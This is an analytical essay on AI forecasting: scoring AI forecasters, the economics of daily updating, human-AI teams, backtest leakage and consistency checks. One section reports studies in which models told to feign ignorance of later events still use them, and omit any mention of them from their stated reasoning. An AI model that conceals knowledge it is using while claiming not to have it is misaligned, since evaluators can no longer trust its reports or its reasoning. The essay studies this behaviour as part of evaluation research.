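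The size of the shortfall shows whether there is a bias. Draw a line of best fit through the predictions, with the actual changes along the horizontal axis. If a forecaster's predictions are neither too large nor too small on average, the slope of that line equals R². Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, which is steeper than 0.49. When it predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged only

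R²/slope = 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80

of that size. By this measure, Opus 5.5 predicted changes that were too large for what it knew, and so did the other four models. The same reasoning applies to people. Missing the largest leaps in AI progress is weak evidence of bias, while forecasts that are too low on average are much stronger evidence.

### Choosing which experiments to run

A researcher who can foresee an experiment's result doesn't need to spend computing time on it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models and people choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The models and people described their experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent ran them all and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 AI chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing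 experiments, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

expert's computing time / model's computing time, to reach the same score.

Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half of the experts' computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

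The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear change of pace. Both measures come from the same experiments, but a forecaster who extrapolated the first would expect far faster progress than one who extrapolated quality.

TasteVal tests whether a model can find good experiments when it quickly gets a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models' successes came mostly from combining or adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the final submissions, and none contained a newly invented component. The tasks don't include choosing which problem to work on or judging where a field will be in a year.

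Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by asking models for the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and because identical experiments vary randomly, no method can average below about 0.21. The best models have closed half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030. Models have quickly become better at choosing experiments than the experts in this test, but their ability to predict the results has improved gradually.

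Results like these also change forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model as an illustration, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the same rate applies to research at leading companies, where experiments are much larger and many run at once.

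### A treaty to slow AI

Many important questions about AI concern what governments will do about it. For the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty that would slow AI and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%.

Alexander's movement has put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He describes an "uh oh" moment on seeing the first number, but he hasn't accepted either number. He thinks the question is unlike those on which AI forecasters have a good track record, and that AI experts have forecast AI better than superforecasters have. He also admits that it looks bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they seriously challenge his views.

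His first argument has some support. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report in which many forecasters note that AI does well on questions with plenty of data but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. No two countries have signed a treaty like this one, so there is no direct base rate. The agreement between the two systems adds little evidence, because they probably rely on similar language models and read many of the same web pages.

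His second argument is weaker, because the experts did better than superforecasters at predicting what AI would be able to do, while a treaty depends on two governments. AI forecasters have roughly matched the best people on general questions, including political ones, that resolve within months. The numbers are also low partly because the question's wording requires several conditions to be met. As an invented example, a 20% chance of any binding agreement on AI between the two countries, a 30% chance that such an agreement would slow development, and a 30% chance that it would then rely on cryptography multiply to 1.8%.

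The pace of AI could still make the forecasts too low. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance if AI progress is very fast, because governments become alarmed, and a 1% chance otherwise. A forecaster who gives very fast progress a 10% chance should put the treaty at

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

If very fast progress instead has a 50% chance, the answer is 5.5%. Someone who trusts an AI forecaster on politics but not on AI could ask it for the 10% and the 1% separately, then combine them using their own probability of very fast progress. The result would still be uncertain, since AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

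Alexander's doubts should also apply to forecasts he would have welcomed. If AI systems can't reliably forecast treaties of this kind, a forecast of 40% would have been no more trustworthy than one of 1%. Even a reliable forecast of 2% wouldn't show whether campaigning for the treaty is worthwhile, because that depends on how much the campaign could raise that chance.

### What outsiders can't see

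AI companies hold the strongest evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and they publish little of it. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the doubling in pace was a one-time gain or will lead to further acceleration. Those two possibilities imply very different forecasts, and neither human nor AI forecasters can recover the missing evidence by reasoning better about the published version.

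Secrecy also removes one of AI forecasters' main advantages. They can read hundreds of public documents for a single question, but reading more doesn't help if the relevant results have never left the company. Some people hear about unreleased models from friends who work on them, but AI forecasters usually have only what is online, including rumours and companies' own claims. Karkar and Chopra's tariff example shows how speculation can mislead AI forecasters.

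Outsiders also have to guess what companies will publish. Epoch AI suggests that some people's forecasts for Cybench were too low because they expected companies to withhold high hacking scores.

The delay before release matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three and a half months before releasing it. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, the best public model's horizon would have been about 70% as long as the company's best model's. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, the public model's is only half as long. This gap does little harm to forecasts of public releases if the delay stays the same, because public models follow the same path a few months later. Forecasts of the company's own research are more likely to be wrong, because its researchers are already using the better model.

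A growing delay between developing AI models and releasing them can hide an acceleration. If the delay lengthens from three months to six over a year, the public sees only nine months' worth of progress in that year. A forecaster who relied on public models would measure the pace as 25% slower than it was, and an AI forecaster that extended the trend perfectly would make the same mistake. A company could avoid this by giving an AI forecaster its internal data and publishing only the forecasts, but outsiders could not check the evidence behind them.

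## Can quick, cheap updating make up for forecasting less far ahead?

An AI forecaster without access to a company's internal data can still update its forecast as soon as the company publishes something. Repeating FutureSearch's $8 forecast about respiratory infections every day for a year would cost about $2,900, far less than a team of human superforecasters would charge to answer once. If nobody can forecast as far ahead when events speed up, frequent updates might make up for some of the loss.

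### What daily forecasts cost

Some systems cost even less. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers from its fall 2025 tournament, the makers of the top 15 bots reported spending about $1.40 a question. At that price, updating forecasts on 1,000 questions every day would cost about half a million dollars a year. At $8 a question, it would cost $2.9 million. If a human team charged $20,000 a question, answering the same 1,000 questions once would cost $20 million.

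AI forecasters can also cover far more questions than people can. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave its bots an hour and a half for each question and its Pros three days. Astral Codex Ten describes AI systems that bet on hundreds of prediction markets a week, while a skilled person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide what to bet. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to do it again, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits and rivals were competing for the rest. Such profits are better evidence of speed and breadth than of accuracy, since a bot can make money by being first to a few badly priced markets.

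### Do frequent updates improve forecasts?

People who update their forecasts frequently tend to be more accurate. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied more than 400,000 forecasts of almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters made large, infrequent changes or restated their first forecast. But the frequent updaters also knew more about their subjects and looked at more information, so making a poor forecaster update every day might not help much.

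A forecaster also has to change its forecast by the right amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), using 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day the news appeared, with an extract from the news in the second prompt. The models often moved their forecasts in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd, but by too little.

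This is weak evidence about the best AI forecasters, because all the models were small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. The comparison probably also understates how much the models responded, because the crowd had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while each model saw a single news item. In one version of the test, the models had to express their confidence as a number from 1 to 10, which is too coarse for the small updates that good forecasters make.

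Frequent forecasts are also noisy, because an AI system can give different answers to the same question on the same day. Suppose its answers vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between today's forecast and yesterday's then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points (4 × √2), even if nothing has happened. Someone who follows 1,000 questions and investigates every change of ten points or more would get nearly 80 false alarms a day. Averaging eight answers each day would cut the standard deviation of the difference to 2 points and remove almost all the false alarms, at eight times the cost.

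### People and AI forecasting together

Many institutions will want a person to check an AI forecast before anyone acts on it. Whether this helps depends on what the person does with the forecast.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, describes a November 2023 trial in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar-rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Two groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo, which had no web access. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to follow the principles of superforecasting and the other's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

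People using the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those using the biased one had an average error 28% lower. The biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked both assistants directly, the good one overestimated the number of migrants by 20% and the biased one by 471%.

Much of this odd result comes from a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number, and the biased assistant's very high forecasts kept its users closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Even a biased assistant may therefore help people who have no idea how large a quantity is. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much better people did than they would have alone.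 It also didn't test whether the participants added anything to the AI's own forecasts.

A smaller and more recent experiment did. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, analysed individual forecasts from 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three. Each team answered ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams could use one of four language models, and Ming later grouped the people in those teams by how they had used it.

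| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of 0.136, only a little better than the people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. According to Ming, they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it.

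The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat all four models, but it is unclear whether their method was the reason, because they were also more curious and more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Ming calls the study a pilot for a larger trial. The questions were also fairly easy. The market's score of 0.035 is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from giving every event a chance of either 4% or 96%. On questions like these, people can make their scores much worse by abandoning a forecast that is nearly certain and correct.

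Human review also limits how often an institution can update. If a person spends ten minutes on each forecast, checking 1,000 a day takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. An institution that wants that many daily forecasts has to leave most of them unchecked and save its reviewers for large changes. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit of human involvement may be temporary, as it was in chess. They write that people could make a difference to a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, but not later.

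### What updating can't recover

Updating a month-old forecast removes the error that comes from events since it was made, but not the rest, which comes from events that haven't happened yet.

Suppose change adds variance v to some quantity each day, as in the random-walk model with a known trend. An official always wants to know what the quantity will be 90 days from now, and the forecaster publishes a new forecast every 30 days. On a typical day, the latest forecast is 15 days old. If H is the number of days ahead that the official needs to see and R is the number of days between forecasts, the average squared error is

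v(H + R/2) = v(90 + 15) = 105v.

If events run twice as fast, each day adds 2v.

| Average squared error, 90 days ahead | New forecast every 30 days | New forecast every day |
|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 105v | 90.5v |
| Doubled speed | 210v | 181v |

Daily forecasts remove 29v of the 105v of error that the doubling adds. Updating every second would remove only 1v more, because the remaining 180v comes from the next 90 days. To bring the error back down to 105v, the official would have to look less far ahead. With a new forecast every 30 days, the official could look 37.5 days ahead, instead of 90, with the same accuracy as before the doubling. With a new forecast every day, the official could look 52 days ahead, about two weeks further.

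The gain is much larger for an institution that used to update rarely. With one forecast a year, as in some surveys of AI researchers, the latest forecast is on average six months old and the error is 272.5v. Switching to daily forecasts would more than make up for events moving twice as fast, and the official would be worse off than before only if they moved more than three times as fast. This assumes that the daily AI forecast is as good as the yearly human one on the day each is made.

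An update also needs new information. Daily forecasts of benchmark scores, for example, will mostly stay the same between releases of major AI models. If a company waits 30 days before publishing a result, the delay adds 60v at the doubled speed, about twice what daily updating saves. Shortly before the outcome, a market price may also be more up to date than an AI forecast, because traders respond to late news faster.

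Updating can help more after a trend break. If a quantity that doubled every 8 months starts to double every 4, it will be 9% above the old trend after one month and 68% above it after six. A forecaster who corrects the trend after a month avoids most of that error. But they need enough data to recognise the break, and running the same forecast again doesn't provide more data.

### Getting a warning in time

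Faster forecasts don't give people more time to act. The banking regulator in the earlier example needed nine months to write a rule and get the banks to comply, but by the fourth year its forecasts were accurate enough only four months ahead. Suppose analysis and drafting take two of the nine months, consultation and approval take three, and the banks need four to change their systems.

AI could speed up the decision itself. If AI can do a months of the work k times as fast, and the other h months still depend on people, the total is

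h + a/k.

If AI makes only the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the regulator needs 7 + 2/10 = 7.2 months. Even if both were instant, the regulator would still need seven months. The total could fall below four months only if AI also shortened the consultation and the banks' own work.

Between October and December 2025, for example, Sarma and colleagues used AI to draft a report on forecasting artificial general intelligence. The AI systems covered a large literature and wrote quickly, while the researchers set the direction, checked facts and corrected recurring errors. The researchers believe this let a small team produce a better report sooner, but they had no comparison team working without AI. Drafting still took up to three months, nearly as long as METR's time horizon has recently taken to double.

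The regulator could save more time by writing the rule, consulting on it and approving it now, but having it take effect only after a stated trigger, such as an AI model breaking into a test network of a certain difficulty. That would leave only the banks' four months, which is exactly as much warning as the regulator has. Frequent updating then becomes valuable, because officials who reviewed the forecasts only once a quarter would lose an average of six weeks of the four months.

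Commitments like this depend on someone noticing promptly that the trigger has occurred. Anthropic's safety policy also has thresholds, and METR concluded in November 2026 that models from July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in it. A four-month delay would use up all of the regulator's warning time. The trigger's wording can also prove ambiguous, as it did for people who bet on a Millennium Prize and then had to argue about what counted as a solution. A rule written two years ahead may address an attack that nobody uses any more.

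Conditional forecasts, which depend on a trigger, can help with that last problem. Before the trigger occurs, the regulator could ask how many banks would suffer a serious breach in the six months after it, with the rule and without it. At $8 per forecast, AI could cover all 100 combinations of 20 possible triggers and five possible responses for $800, and the regulator could repeat the forecasts each month to see whether its rule still looked useful. However, AI systems have been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and nobody can score a forecast whose trigger never occurs.

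It can also make sense to act on a forecast that is not very accurate. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth preparing whenever the chance of the event is above

C/L.

Suppose preparing for an attack costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage. The regulator should then prepare whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, even if nobody can be much more precise than that nine months ahead. If it prepares for 20 threats that each have a 15% chance, it will spend $200 million and prevent about $300 million of damage. About 17 of the 20 preparations will prove unnecessary, which may be hard to defend in public. The forecasts must also be well calibrated, because if the true chance were 5%, the same spending would prevent only about $100 million of damage.

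Early-warning teams try to shorten the time between an event and the response. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes. A team like this could tell a bank about a new kind of attack within a day, whereas a quarterly review would take six weeks on average. That would be early enough for the bank's security team, which needs two weeks to install a fix, but not for a regulator that hadn't yet started writing its rule. AI can help such a team follow more questions, but the team also needs people who will respond to its warnings and have the money and authority to act.

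### Will institutions be too slow?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that decisions will fall behind technology. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they imagine the past century at that speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

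If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people can't think, talk and learn ten times as fast, and that many institutions keep to fixed schedules. To decision-makers, a tenfold speedup would be as if technology advanced at its usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help a great deal, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove obstacles to using AI, test AI tools for decision-making and begin designing new institutions before such a speedup happens.

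Their tenfold acceleration is a forecast, and the best measurement so far is the doubling at one company. But even a doubling would be a problem for slow institutions, since as much would change during a nine-month rule-making process as used to change in eighteen months. They also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could speed up most, while drug development would still wait for slow experiments. A medicines regulator may therefore have more time to adapt than one that deals with cyberattacks.

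One reply is that people inside slow institutions can use AI without waiting for permission. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals. Hospitals had made little progress with specialised AI tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Officials could similarly ask an AI forecaster for advice today. But they can't issue a banking rule alone, whereas a doctor can change a patient's treatment after consulting a chatbot.

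Easy access doesn't guarantee that people will listen either. Astral Codex Ten is pessimistic about this because people with AI systems on their phones still repeat claims that a quick check would refute. Trust in AI forecasters may grow if they make several good predictions that the public notices, but according to the post, that will probably take many years.

Institutions can also move much faster in an emergency. Vaccines had usually taken many years, but Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. That speed depended partly on earlier research into related coronaviruses and on decades of work on vaccine technology.

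## How can a forecaster be trusted before its long-range forecasts resolve?

A regulator that starts writing a rule two years before it is needed has to act on a forecast that nobody can score until those two years have passed. By then, the system being scored will probably have been replaced. In Metaculus's contest, the bots were far behind the Pros in mid-2025 and almost level with them by spring 2026, so the 2025 record was out of date within a year. Even one season's score may cover more than one model, because Metaculus lets bot makers switch to newer models partway through. A good score from two years of slow change may also be a poor guide to how well a system forecasts when events speed up.

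### How many questions does a track record need?

Short-range forecasts resolve sooner, but measuring skill still takes many of them. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the bots and Pros on 99 shared questions, and its estimate of the gap between them was uncertain by about 3.6 points either way. Halving that margin would take about four times as many questions.

That calculation treats the questions as unrelated. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they provide only as much information as

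n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of just 0.01, 99 questions are worth 50 independent ones and 396 are worth 80, so asking four times as many reduces the margin of error by only a fifth. Long-range questions about AI are probably more closely correlated than that, because the speed of AI progress affects nearly all of them.

When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also rank first by gambling on that event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a test on US politics in 2025, with forecasts made before the 2024 election. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a good chance of ranking first, while an honest one that allows for both results almost never will. The same could happen with AI. If ten forecasters always assume an acceleration and ten never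 do, one group will score very well whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with different major events, but AI progress has had only about three major surprises since 2022.

### How answers leak into a backtest

Backtesting lets researchers check long-range forecasts without waiting years for the results. They give a forecaster only what people knew on some past date, then ask about events that have since happened. In principle, they could test two-year forecasts in an afternoon, but information about the outcomes often leaks to the forecaster.

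The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 could include that question only because she had died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster that knew the date of the test could therefore rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Questions about AI milestones are especially vulnerable. If a backtest in 2026 includes questions about what AI will do by 2030, most of those with known answers will be about milestones AI has already reached, so a forecaster that always expects fast progress will look excellent.

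Search engines can also leak later information, even when researchers restrict the dates, because today's engine still ranks the older pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Companies' stated cut-off dates for training data aren't reliable either. GPT-4o responded that it had no information about events after October 2023, its official cut-off. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

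### AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the investment firm Bridgewater's forecasting system, which has the best-documented backtest. Several AI agents research each question separately, and another agent looks into their disagreements. The system then recalibrates the final probability by moving it further from 50%.

| Brier score | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
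|---|---|---|
| Backtest, 498 ForecastBench questions | 0.108 | 0.111 (superforecasters) |
| Backtest, updated ForecastBench set | 0.110 | 0.115 (superforecasters) |
| Backtest, 1,610 market questions | 0.126 | 0.111 (market) |
| Live test, 64 markets | 0.100 | 0.111 (market) |

The differences from the superforecasters weren't statistically significant, so the results suggest that the system matched them rather than beat them. The system's main language model had finished training before the events, so information about the outcomes was most likely to leak in through search. In one case, the researchers asked a search service about a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025 because the page displayed a live price.

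Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for such leaks and estimated that they affected about 1.65% of search results. In what they call a worst-case test, they changed the forecast to 50% on every question that had at least five suspected leaks. The score worsened by 0.0007, about a fifth of the system's lead over the superforecasters. But when people checked a sample of search results, the language model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine, so the true worst case could be somewhat worse.

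The amount of leakage also depends on which model does the searching. When Alur and colleagues put a different OpenAI model into their system, it scored 0.108 on the market questions, well ahead of the next-best model's 0.120. A developer who checked only the scores would have chosen that model, but the researchers called its result a mirage after finding that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

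The live test avoids leakage, but its 64 markets are too few to show that the system beat the market. All of them closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, so the result supports the backtest at very short horizons and provides no evidence about forecasts a year or two ahead.

### Leaks matter most when events are surprising

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as something that pulls the honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If it moves the forecast a fraction w of the way, it removes

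w(2 − w)

of the squared error. Moving halfway removes three-quarters of it. For example, if an honest forecast of 20% becomes 60% and the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.16. If the honest forecast was already 90%, the same half-strength leak improves the score by less than 0.01.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, plus news-style documents about forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. With 64 documents per question, including the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions, but the general pattern held.

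Leaks of later information into a backtest are a serious problem when testing whether a forecaster can anticipate a trend break. The most useful backtest would cover a period such as 2024, when AI progress unexpectedly sped up. But those outcomes surprised people and received a lot of coverage, so a leak would improve the score most on the questions the test was meant to examine.

The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cut-offs. Four of the five appeared to have leaks, although they couldn't have seen any of the answers. The comparison can mislead because a model's knowledge goes out of date, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

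Separating the two requires outside evidence, such as a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. Using such a comparison, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 but no significant leakage in five other models. But these tests could miss an effect of about 0.05, which is more than ten times AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters. They can therefore reveal a badly flawed backtest but can't confirm that a near-tie is genuine.

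### Can a model pretend not to know?

If models could ignore what they had learned after a given date, researchers could test them on decades of past events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on events they could have read about than on later ones. The instruction removed 48% of that difference.

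The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions from after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Some of DeepSeek's advantage could come from legitimate background knowledge, as Zhang and Stadie's work suggests, but a gap this large is hard to explain without leaked answers.

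Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is using leaked knowledge of later events. When told to reason step by step, models trained specifically for reasoning avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of cases, but their scores showed more signs of leaked knowledge than other models' scores did.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with economic facts, such as the US inflation rate in June 2023. When they asked GPT-5 to "predict" such figures, 39% of its responses acknowledged prior knowledge of the answer. Telling it to answer as if it were the month before reduced that share to 1% but barely changed its accuracy, which shows that it still had access to the answers.

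A clean backtest therefore has to use events from after a model's training ended, preferably with a few months' margin, so longer horizons require older models. In December 2026, for example, a clean two-year backtest needs a model whose training data ended by late 2024. GPT-5 qualifies, with a cut-off of September 2024, but OpenAI has since replaced it several times. Developers have also trained models solely on text from before a chosen date, but Qian and colleagues found that the small ones available did little better than chance on the study's questions.

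### Consistency checks

Other tests don't need outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) looks for contradictions between a forecaster's answers. Its software takes a question, generates logically related ones, and asks the forecaster each one separately. It then calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

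For example, the banking regulator might ask an AI forecaster three questions about next year and get these answers:

- There is a 40% chance that an AI model will break into a certain test network.
- If that happens, there is a 50% chance of a serious breach at a bank.
- There is a 30% chance that both will happen.

The first two answers imply that the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, not 30%. Suppose the forecaster had to trade at its own probabilities, with each winning bet paying $1 and the second bet refunded if there is no break-in. A trader could then make a profit whatever happened.

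| Trader's gain or loss | No break-in | Break-in, no breach | Break-in and breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "both" for 30¢ | +30¢ | +30¢ | −70¢ |
| Buy "breach if break-in" for 50¢ | 0 | −50¢ | +50¢ |
| Buy half a bet on "break-in" for 20¢ | −20¢ | +30¢ | +30¢ |
| Total | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |

Paleka and colleagues apply the same principle with a slightly different betting rule. They allow for small inconsistencies because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A forecaster fails if, for example, it gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this simple test more than half the time.

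Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions that resolved in mid-2024. The check in the banking example had the strongest correlation with the Brier score, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. All ten checks combined had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than a measure of the model's general capability. Some individual checks had correlations that were near zero or negative.

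These correlations come from a small group of forecasters built on eight models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. One that always answers 50% passes the test of opposites, because its two answers add up to 100%. It fails the banking check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may be one reason that check was more informative. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Training a model to pass the checks could therefore make them less useful as a test.

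The group also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Developers can run them now, but nobody will know until the questions resolve whether consistency predicts accuracy that far ahead.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Perhaps the most natural substitute is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who have done well on short-range ones. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for both, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the others.

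So short-range scores can't settle the tournament's disagreements about long-term risk. Short-range skill may still help with long-range forecasts, since nobody yet knows whose long-range forecasts were right. The best forecasters could also disagree because the evidence about 2100 is weak.

The comparison could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If half the variation in short-range scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, which is too small to be significant. The overall score also combines AI with climate technology, where optimism was a disadvantage, so it is a poor guide to whose view of AI to trust.

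The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will let researchers compare accuracy at about three years with accuracy at about eight. There may never be a good test of forecasts about the risks themselves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

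### Which tests still work when the pace changes?

A backtest measures how well a forecaster would have done in the period it covers. If the pace of events has changed since then, a good result is mainly evidence of skill under the old conditions. For example, a forecaster that always extends the previous trend would do well in any backtest without a trend break, but badly as soon as one occurred.

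Consistency checks don't depend on past conditions, and a developer can repeat them whenever a model or the world changes. A forecaster can assume slow progress in every answer without contradicting itself, but the checks can still help expose that assumption. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040. If it separately gave a 40% chance if AI transforms medical research and 5% if not, the 7% would imply only about a 6% chance of such a transformation. If the system instead put that chance at 30%, its answers would together imply a 15.5% chance of halving infections, not 7%. The user would then know that these answers needed re-examining, though not which one was wrong.

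Recent short-range scores are the only one of these tests that uses outcomes from the new conditions. They are most informative when the forecaster commits to a path as well as an endpoint. For example, a forecaster might predict that METR's time horizon will rise from 3 hours to 24 in two years, doubling every eight months, which implies about 4.2 hours after four months. If the record has reached 6 hours by then, the horizon has doubled in four months. At that pace it would reach 192 hours after two years, so the user has reason to doubt the original forecast 20 months before it resolves. One unusually good model could cause the same early miss, so the user would need to check several more releases.

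Yes-or-no events have no such path, but they often have earlier steps. A forecaster that gives a 2% chance of a treaty to slow AI can also estimate how likely the two governments are to open formal talks within six months. Scoring many forecasts like this would test how well it predicts the early stages of diplomacy under current conditions, but not the later stages, when the governments would have to agree on terms and AI might be much more capable.
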